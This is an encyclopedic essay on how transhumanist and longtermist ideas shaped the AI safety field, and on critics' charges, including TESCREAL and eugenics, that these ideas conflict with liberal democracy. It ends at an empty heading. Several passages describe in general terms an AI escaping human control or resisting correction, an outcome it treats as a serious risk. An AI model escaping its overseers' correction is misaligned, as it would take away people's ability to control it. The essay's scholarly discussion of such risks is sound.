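# Transhumanist and longtermist ideas in AI safety, and the dispute over their influence on public debate

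## Transhumanism, longtermism and the AI safety field

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with the most extreme case, in which a highly capable AI escapes human control and kills everyone, or permanently prevents people from deciding humanity's future. Several of the first organisations to study that case had founders or donors from two movements, transhumanism and effective altruism. Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human lifespan, intellect and body. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

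Critics argue that some assumptions the field adopted from these movements are hard to reconcile with liberal democracy, and that a few wealthy donors have spread them in government and the press. These critics include academics on the left, political opponents on the right, and some researchers who study existential risk. By autumn 2026 the dispute had reached American national politics.

### The ideas

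In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described human nature as a work in progress and hoped that people would eventually become posthuman, by which he meant beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans. Transhumanists believe, for example, that medicine should try to halt ageing and that anyone who wants the treatment should be free to take it. Bostrom thought that everyone, not just a tiny elite, should have the chance to become posthuman, and that people who prefer to stay as they are should be free to do so. Transhumanists need not believe that technology will turn out well, and Bostrom warned that it could widen inequality or wipe out intelligent life. They need not fear AI either. Ben Goertzel, president of the transhumanist association Humanity+, thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low or nonexistent, according to the essay *Transhumanism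 and AI toward prosperity or extinction*.

Bostrom's essay also defines existential risk as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, a world dictatorship that never ends can count as an existential catastrophe, even if the whole population survives. Someone can accept the concept and worry about engineered pandemics or nuclear war, yet think the fear of AI is overblown.

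The name "effective altruism" dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, members of that charity and of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists believe that the choice of charity matters enormously; the introductory essay *Effective altruism in depth* says that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Effective altruists can disagree about which causes to support, and many give to malaria prevention or animal welfare and nothing to work on AI. They also don't have to be utilitarians, who hold that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being in total. Unlike a strict utilitarian, an effective altruist can think that she is morally required to give only a limited part of her income.

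Longtermism came out of the same circles. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* reproduces two definitions by the philosopher William MacAskill: longtermism is the view that improving the far future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority. *Introduction to longtermism* rests the case for the weaker view on three premises: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and what people do now may predictably affect how their lives go.

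The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill gives a calculation for the second premise. It assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with at least ten billion lives in each century. Over those ten million centuries, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Multiplying by the 0.1 per cent chance gives 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, expected future people. The estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

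Numbers of that size explain why longtermists care so much about extinction. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), longtermists increasingly support their view by pointing to catastrophes that would prevent future generations from being born, and many of them, when pressed to say which catastrophes, name AI as the leading source of such risk in this century. Someone can accept part of this reasoning and reject the rest. A longtermist may reject the strong version and rank global poverty just as high, or may doubt the forecasts about AI. She need not be a utilitarian either, since none of the three premises mentions maximising total well-being. Philosophers still argue over how well the view fares on other moral theories, and the PhilPapers bibliography lists work testing it against egalitarianism, risk aversion, and the position that an act is bad only if it is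 bad for someone.

The rationalist community is more a social circle than a doctrine. It formed around LessWrong, a forum that grew out of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. A typical member believes that people make systematic errors of reasoning and can learn to make fewer. Members took the possibility of dangerous AI seriously long before most academics did. People who post on the forum do not necessarily accept Yudkowsky's forecasts or effective altruism.

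### The organisations

Yudkowsky's institute is the oldest of the main AI safety organizations. He founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI smarter than humans. Within about three years he had concluded that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute shifted most of its research to this difficulty, now known as the alignment problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome of the present course and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

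Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its small staff of philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists helped with the early development of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment as subjects of study. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing notice, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

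The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, its research covers biological and environmental risks as well as AI. Since November 2023 it has been one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

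Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which does more campaigning than the university centres. The institute's *Our history* dates its founding to May 2014, with a launch event at MIT. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs it, and it has more than 20 full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. It is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

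The funder Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. It also funds malaria vaccine trials, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing, so its grants reflect effective altruism's range of causes, not just longtermism.

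These five, together with the training programmes and advocacy groups organised around existential risk from AI, make up the existential-risk network.

### AI safety outside the network

The network is only part of AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers found through influential works, and narrowed some 2,800 candidates to 383 with the need for safe AI as a stated motive. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors or unusual cases in the data that make systems go wrong. Others dealt with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a system, or with machines that learn by trial and error and may do damage while they learn. None of this work requires a view about the distant future, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see it as the same sort of work that engineers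 do to keep aircraft and medicines safe.

The review's search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints, along with forums such as LessWrong, where members of the existential-risk network discuss much of their work. So the review shows that a large body of safety research exists apart from the network, but not what share of the field the network makes up.

Companies and governments now work on safety too, and the boundary is harder to draw in their case. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of the focus on superintelligence, cites two examples in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) to show how far that focus has spread: OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, and Britain's Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, businesses, venture capital and philanthropists. Yet an engineer or civil servant can want to keep a powerful system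 under control for ordinary reasons of security or liability, without sharing the network's philosophy.

### AI ethics

The rival research community is called AI ethics. Its members study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers, and they draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If a program that screens job applicants keeps rejecting disabled people, a safety researcher might look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would more likely ask who chose the objective, whose past decisions supplied the data, and whether an employer should use such a program at all.

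The pause letter of 2023 made the dispute public. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, as well as angry replies from researchers who thought it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the complaints on each side. Ethics researchers criticize alignment researchers for weak evidence, social homogeneity and an outsized share of money and attention. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and resort to insults. Bristow and colleagues attribute the dispute partly to a factual disagreement about how likely an AI beyond human control is. They also warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes and that many people belong to neither.

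The division shows up in who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by vocabulary. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two, and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. That percentage may overstate the separation, because 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the set had used the vocabulary of both fields.

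### Liberal democratic values

People on all sides of this dispute consider themselves supporters of democracy, so the accusation of being undemocratic needs a definition. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to the critics, defines democracy in passing as a system in which citizens choose their leaders by voting, people may criticise those in charge, and the same laws apply to everyone. The argument over AI safety depends on four slightly more specific commitments.

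Equal civic standing means that no adult counts for more than another as a citizen, however clever, healthy or rich. A law that gave cognitively enhanced people a second vote would violate it. Individual rights protect a person even when overriding them would raise total welfare. For example, a government may not imprison an innocent man to make many others feel safer. Officials must also be accountable to the public. They owe citizens reasons for a policy that don't depend on accepting one contested philosophy, and citizens can vote the policy out. A government that takes emergency powers must account for them to courts and legislators and give them up when the crisis ends.

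An idea might conflict with one of these commitments but not the other three, so a critic who calls longtermism undemocratic still has to say which one they mean.

### The critique as five claims

The critique runs together several accusations that need different evidence. Separated, they come to five.

1. The field descends from transhumanism. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, called the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique centred on anti-Black racism, repeats a related charge from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies.
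2. Transhumanist values are built into the field's concepts. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant school in the study of existential risk, which they name the techno-utopian approach, defines its subject as the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions.
3. Those values conflict with liberal democracy. Cremer and Kemp hold that most human beings do not share them. The full claim goes further: acting on them would violate equal standing, individual rights, public accountability or the limits on emergency power.
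4. Concentrated money spreads them. Gleiberman ties the longtermist agenda to the financial interests of technology billionaires who support the movement.
5. Public debate is distorted as a result. In the usual version, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, attention to extinction draws talent, funding and concern away from people whom AI is already harming.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A field can originate in transhumanism and later abandon transhumanist values, much as astronomy outgrew astrology. MIRI, for example, gave up its founding aim within about three years. Bristow and colleagues argue more generally that a research community may have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions.

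Even if transhumanist values did survive, for instance in the definition of existential risk, they would conflict with liberal democracy only if they required something such as unequal citizenship or rule without consent. Bostrom's version includes individual choice and wide access. It is unclear whether those assurances would hold in a world with posthumans.

Ideas hostile to democracy may never spread beyond academia, or may spread without rich backers. MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with starting a much wider discussion of extinction in 2023 than had existed before. Even when money does help an idea reach ministries and newspapers, it doesn't necessarily distort debate, since donors also fund campaigns about malaria and housing. To show distortion, a critic needs some estimate of how much attention extinction would have received without that money, and evidence that the extra attention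 came at the expense of other subjects.

The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. Bristow and colleagues argue that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and can draw regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance and towards hypothetical systems. If companies are steering the conversation this way, public debate suffers regardless of whether any transhumanists ever worked on AI safety.

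## How far AI safety grew out of transhumanism

Some of the first people to work on AI safety were transhumanists. Several of them had met in the 1990s through the Extropians, a transhumanist group that formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and ran a busy mailing list. The name plays on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay, which Extropians hoped living beings could escape. Gleiberman describes them as libertarians, often hostile to the very idea of government, who wanted radical new technology as soon as possible. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a friendly account of people who try to prevent global disasters, members included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler later spent years together at the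 Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky founded what is now MIRI.

Some transhumanists did not like the Extropians' politics. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, since renamed Humanity+. Gleiberman lists it as one of several organizations whose founders wanted to drop the Extropians' rhetoric and be heard by academics and policymakers.

### From hope to fear

Yudkowsky's institute first raised money to hasten the Singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Its staff expected the resulting machine to deal directly with cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty, and in a 2002 appeal that Gleiberman quotes, they asked whether there was "anywhere else where a small donation would do more good". Yudkowsky changed his mind soon afterwards. His excitement about AI "had turned to terror", Ough writes, and the institute took up alignment research as a result.

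Hope for AI persisted alongside fear of it. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that it would be a tragedy if humanity never built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He thought that loss would be comparable to AGI wiping everyone out.

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal. According to Ough, Bostrom worried at the time that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. The network's central concept, existential risk, therefore entered the literature as a transhumanist's list of threats to the transhumanist project. Both Bostrom's critics and his admirers consider the paper important. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, credits it and Bostrom's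 later papers with helping to establish existential risk as an academic field.

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author, provided the money for an institute. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. According to a story told at the institute, the two men sat together at a dinner, and Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. The story is second-hand, since Bostrom can't recall which dinner it was and Martin died in 2013. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it paid for a few people to work at the Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

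Those people spent their first years mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. One of their main projects, funded by the European Union, dealt with drugs and devices that might improve thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote an influential paper on the technology needed for whole-brain emulation, which would copy a human mind onto a computer. The staff largely wound down the enhancement work and turned to AI only in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to improve quickly.

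By then they had also helped to start related movements. In 2006 they co-founded *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, met William MacAskill in 2009, and the two founded Giving What We Can. Ough, who admires these people, and Gleiberman, who distrusts them, largely agree on who knew whom. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did grow out of transhumanism.

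### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear of losing control of intelligent machines is older than the Extropians, however, and came from mathematicians. Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if people use a machine that works too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. His warning describes fairly well what researchers now call the alignment problem.

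Jack Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, set out the argument for runaway growth in machine intelligence in 1965. If engineers built a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI back further, to John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

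According to Grba, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge had extended Good's idea into the Singularity by the late 1980s, and Yudkowsky later put that word in his institute's name. On this point, then, the transhumanists took over an idea from computing and built a movement and some organisations around it, which Turing, Wiener and Good had never tried to do.

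Computer scientists also had their own reasons for working on AI safety. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that machines that pursue fixed goals very efficiently could escape correction if people specify the goals badly. A reader can accept this argument without any interest in posthumans. The engineering research on noise and outliers that makes up much of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review did not depend on Russell's or Bostrom's ideas.

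The two lines have since overlapped. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and afterwards helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Ough notes that this method now underlies every major language model. Most engineers who use it have probably never thought about its connection to the institute, and they don't need to for the method to work.

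### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres looked beyond the history of two institutes and asked why companies are trying to build AGI at all. Gebru is a computer scientist whose departure from Google followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the moral framework behind much of the effort to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

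The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect a technological Singularity to transform the world. Cosmists, as Ben Goertzel described them in a manifesto, expect people to merge with technology, upload their minds, and eventually achieve most of what religions have promised.

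Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements belong together because the same people keep appearing in them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for instance, fit several of the labels. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the movements to sprawling suburbs without clear borders, each growing out of earlier ones.

The third step is the link to eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the article, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change human traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the seven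 ideologies as examples of this second wave. They say that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism and that the other six are closely tied to it.

Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the development of AI a moral obligation. Torres sees these visions of apocalypse and utopia as two sides of one faith, since both men expect AGI to be powerful enough to decide the fate of the species. Grba similarly complains that in stories of superintelligence in general, one can often replace "superintelligence" with "deity" without changing the meaning.

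Gebru and Torres conclude from this that people should stop trying to build AGI. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. They also object that the attempt consumes enormous amounts of energy and data, which does the most harm to people who are already badly off, and that companies can describe themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

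The last part of the argument, that a machine meant to do everything cannot be tested, is the strongest, and it does not need the rest. Whether such a machine can be tested does not depend on who first thought of it, so learning about Galton will not change the mind of someone who believes that developers can test general systems well enough.

The claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI needs different evidence. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. Still, they can point to some connections. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two existential-risk organisations, was an early investor in DeepMind. Shortly before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Even Ough concedes that men like Altman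 might have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. It is therefore plausible that the ideas made the first serious attempts to build AGI happen sooner, but investors would probably keep funding such work today even if every transhumanist lost interest.

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, grants that the bundle has a shared background. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get very strange very soon, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will have trouble following their quarrel. But Brennan accuses Torres of confusing the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. The participants also disagree on the question that matters most in practice,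 since Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths.

The confusion is easy to make because Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. In the Truthdig article, the term first means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition would include a woman who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and reads LessWrong, even if she has no interest in extending her life. Torres also calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations on transhumanism, so those four overlap by definition. Evidence is needed for an overlap between transhumanism and the other three ideologies, which are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. That evidence is good for their founders but much weaker for their members.

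The other reply comes from the left. James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They object that critics lump a varied set of thinkers into one reactionary plot by Silicon Valley elites. In their view, the left should correct the faults of these philosophies and offer its own futurism, in which technology frees people in general. They were still making this case in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* Their views count against the claim that transhumanism is right-wing by nature. However, "conspiracy theory" is too strong a label for the critics' account, because the friendships and shared institutions that Torres describes are real.

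### Eugenics and the 1996 email

The charge of eugenics rests partly on transhumanism's history. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres classes transhumanism itself as "liberal eugenics", a term philosophers use for genetic improvement chosen by parents rather than imposed by the state. Many transhumanists would accept that description but deny that it is an accusation. People abhor the older eugenics mainly because officials sterilised people against their will and ranked races by worth. A couple choosing among embryos does neither, though the practice may be wrong for other reasons.

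Gebru and Torres's argument therefore depends on their further claim that the old prejudices survived along with the interest in heredity. They cite offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on race and IQ, and a general preoccupation with intelligence. Torres also quotes the 2002 paper on existential risks, in which Bostrom considered the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children, until humanity became a "less brainy but more fertile species". Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and he did not present this as an urgent danger. But he included it in his list of risks, and eugenicists in the 1920s often voiced the same fear.

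The most damaging document is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion about offensive ways of putting things, he gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of the blunt style he liked, and said he thought the sentence was true. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly, and used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear the sentence. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

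Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, describes finding the email the year before. Bostrom heard that Torres would probably publish it, and on 9 January 2023 he released it himself through Sandberg's Twitter account, with a new apology. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," he wrote. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing that this was not his area of expertise.

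Torres replied that Bostrom had apologised for the slur without retracting his claim about race and intelligence. A former member of the institute's staff told Ough that the apology was "insensitive". Oxford suspended Bostrom while the university and the philosophy faculty investigated, and in August 2023 a university representative told him that they did not consider him or his views racist. The university also judged the apology sincere, and he went back to work. When the institute closed the following year, Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part. He told Ough that the university said it had not.

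Both sides can be right about the apology. Bostrom plainly condemned the email but left open the factual question his critics most wanted him to settle. Oxford's finding concerned his own views, not the philosophy he helped to found, so it resolves less than his supporters might wish. The critics' case is limited too, because an email from 1996 is poor evidence about the attitudes of people who joined the field twenty or thirty years later, many of whom first learned of it from the news.

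### Gleiberman's charge of disguise

Gleiberman goes beyond claiming shared origins and argues that leading transhumanists deliberately recast their project as humanitarian to make it respectable. She calls the recast version "transhumanitarianism" and says they later carried it into effective altruism, where poverty relief drew people in. Some of its advocates promised that new technology would save lives, while others stressed the danger of extinction. She thinks the second approach, which she calls inoculation, worked better because a movement that admits the risks of its own project is harder to attack.

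Her best document is a 2002 strategy paper by Hughes. He told fellow transhumanists that they would win more public support if they worked for safe technology and affirmed democratic values such as fairness. He argued that they should give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and ensure that everyone can get them. The paper does show intent, because Hughes was thinking about how transhumanism looked to outsiders and recommended talking about safety as one way to improve its image.

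It is less clear that Hughes was recommending a disguise. He is a socialist, and when he told libertarian friends that their programme was both unpopular and unjust, he may have believed both. He was still expressing egalitarian views on a podcast 23 years later. He also wrote the paper a decade before anyone used the name "effective altruism", and nothing in it ties Ord or MacAskill to his plan.

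Gleiberman's other early sources mostly show people who reasoned alike. The Singularity Institute appealed for donations in terms much like those of later effective altruism, such as the greatest good for a given amount of money. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, argued similarly in 2006. He pointed out that ageing kills over 100,000 people a day and concluded that curing it would save more lives than anything else. But neither was hiding transhumanism behind charity, since the institute openly asked for money to build a superhuman AI and de Grey openly asked for money to end ageing.

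Bostrom was also open about his reasons. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that delay in settling space means an immense number of possible lives are never lived, and that for a utilitarian the risk of never settling it at all matters even more. He concluded that utilitarians should above all reduce existential risk. Gleiberman is right that later longtermists built on this paper, and Greaves and MacAskill cite it. But the Trojan horse comparison implies concealment, and Bostrom published his argument in a journal and told a reporter in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

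The personal links support Gleiberman's argument better than the texts do. Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 and was working at Bostrom's institute when he and MacAskill founded their charity, so he knew the case for the far future before he began recruiting donors for the poor. But Ord had also pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, which suggests that his concern for the poor was sincere. Newcomers to effective altruism often did hear about malaria first and AI later, and some felt misled. To show that the founders planned it that way from the start, Gleiberman would need something like a letter or memo in which they said so, and the documents from the early 2000s don't include one.

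### What an origin can prove

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the dream is no reason to accept or reject the structure. Similarly, the alignment problem is no less real because some of the people who first worried about it wanted to live forever.

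*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the origins of ideas held by critics of AI safety. It traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarian faith to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century, which later influenced parts of the left. This history may be accurate, but it does not refute Gebru and Torres, just as their account of longtermism's origins does not refute longtermism.

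Still, a claim's origin can be evidence when people have to take the claim on trust. A minister who cannot check a forecast of human extinction has good reason to ask what the forecasters were hoping for, just as a patient has good reason to ask who paid for a drug trial. Origins also matter when a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true. An Extropian who expected to die unless superintelligence arrived within his lifetime had a strong motive to believe that it would, so his confidence on that point should count for little.

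The same motive could distort forecasts of doom, since they too assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The pairing of utopia and apocalypse is therefore a serious point against the early transhumanists, but it has less force against the belief that such an AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky came to that belief after building an institute on the opposite assumption, which gave him strong reasons to keep his old opinion. Turing and Wiener, who were not hoping for technology to make them immortal, had reached a similar worry decades before. As researchers become able to measure more of what AI systems do, people also have less need to rely on the hopes expressed on a mailing list in the 1990s.

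A field's origins can also suggest where to look for hidden assumptions. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro use them this way in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), the most recent scholarly restatement of the eugenics argument. Following Gebru and Torres, they contend that safety researchers neglect racism because of the field's intellectual roots, not by accident. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 classified as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

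The method explains part of that result. Each paper could have only one main label, and Silva and Oduro defined discrimination as a subject for AI ethics, so a paper about racial bias would rarely have been labeled as safety. Another of their figures partly avoids this problem. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The gap between the two vocabularies is real, but the counts can't show that eugenics caused it. Many technical specialties seldom mention race, including some that eugenicists never worked in, and a test of the ancestry claim would have to compare safety research with those.

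Torres has become harsher and now relies less on genealogy, making accusations that readers can assess without knowing who was on the Extropian list. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and warns that the AI company Anthropic's planned share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Much of the case concerns conduct: the fraud of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill had encouraged to get rich for charity, and the purchase of an Oxfordshire manor house by a movement that preaches frugality. Torres has also put more weight on the charge that some AGI enthusiasts would welcome the replacement of humanity by machines, which the Center for Genetics and Society reports under Torres's phrase "human extinctionist preferences".

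## What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definition of existential risk is a likely place for transhumanist values to survive in AI safety, if they survive there at all. Researchers who agree on which outcomes count as catastrophes have already judged which futures are worth having, and a newcomer who learns the term may adopt that judgement without noticing.

### Two definitions and three cases

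In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential as existential catastrophes. His refined definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), as Cremer and Kemp quote it, covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential for "desirable future development".

Both versions depend on the word "potential", which means roughly the best that intelligent life from Earth could still achieve. In 2013 Bostrom tied it to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has as much "economic productivity and control over nature" as it can feasibly get. Humanity can fail by dying out before that stage, by surviving but never reaching it, by reaching it in a hopelessly flawed form, or by reaching it and then ruining what it has built.

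Extinction is the simplest case, but even here Bostrom had to make a value judgement. He noted in 2002 that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary disappearance should not count as a disaster, so he was assuming that being alive is no worse than not existing. Few people will object to that assumption, but more may be surprised that the definition does not require *Homo sapiens* to survive. It covers intelligent life that began on Earth, so humans could gradually turn into posthumans until no ordinary people remained, and no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

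Bostrom used the word "crunch" for any outcome in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. A billion years of peace and good health with roughly today's technology would be a crunch if people never became posthuman, though many would call it a triumph. One of Bostrom's examples of a crunch is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to stay in power. A crunch can also happen because the step to posthumanity proves too difficult. In the 2013 scheme, the peaceful world counts as a failure because its progress levelled off before technological maturity.

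On this view, a contented world that stays as it is forever is an existential catastrophe because it realises only a tiny fraction of the possible value. A posthuman civilisation spread across many stars could contain vastly more happiness than the best possible Earth. Someone who doesn't judge a society by what it could have become has no reason to call the contented world a catastrophe.

Bostrom was more tentative about this case than his critics sometimes suggest. In 2002 he thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction and advised readers not to dwell on them, and in 2013 he wrote that closing off the posthuman future "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp also go too far when they say that his definition makes the contented world and a nuclear extinction morally equivalent, since two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad.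 Still, a person who cares only about the fraction of astronomical value achieved would find the two almost equally bad.

Almost anyone would call a global dictatorship a catastrophe, but for Bostrom, whether it is an existential one depends on how long it lasts. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible, yet he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. A permanent regime would qualify, and Bostrom would call it a "shriek" if it controlled a posthuman world and realised only a small part of the good that world could contain. A liberal objects to the same regime because it denies people their rights, whether or not they would ever have become posthuman.

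Bostrom conceded that his categories depended on values, since nobody can tell which outcomes are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. He left open whether to give special weight to people now alive, many of whom want to become posthuman before they die. With that weighting, a smooth transition eighty years from now would still be a disaster, because it would come too late for nearly all of them.

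### The astronomical stakes

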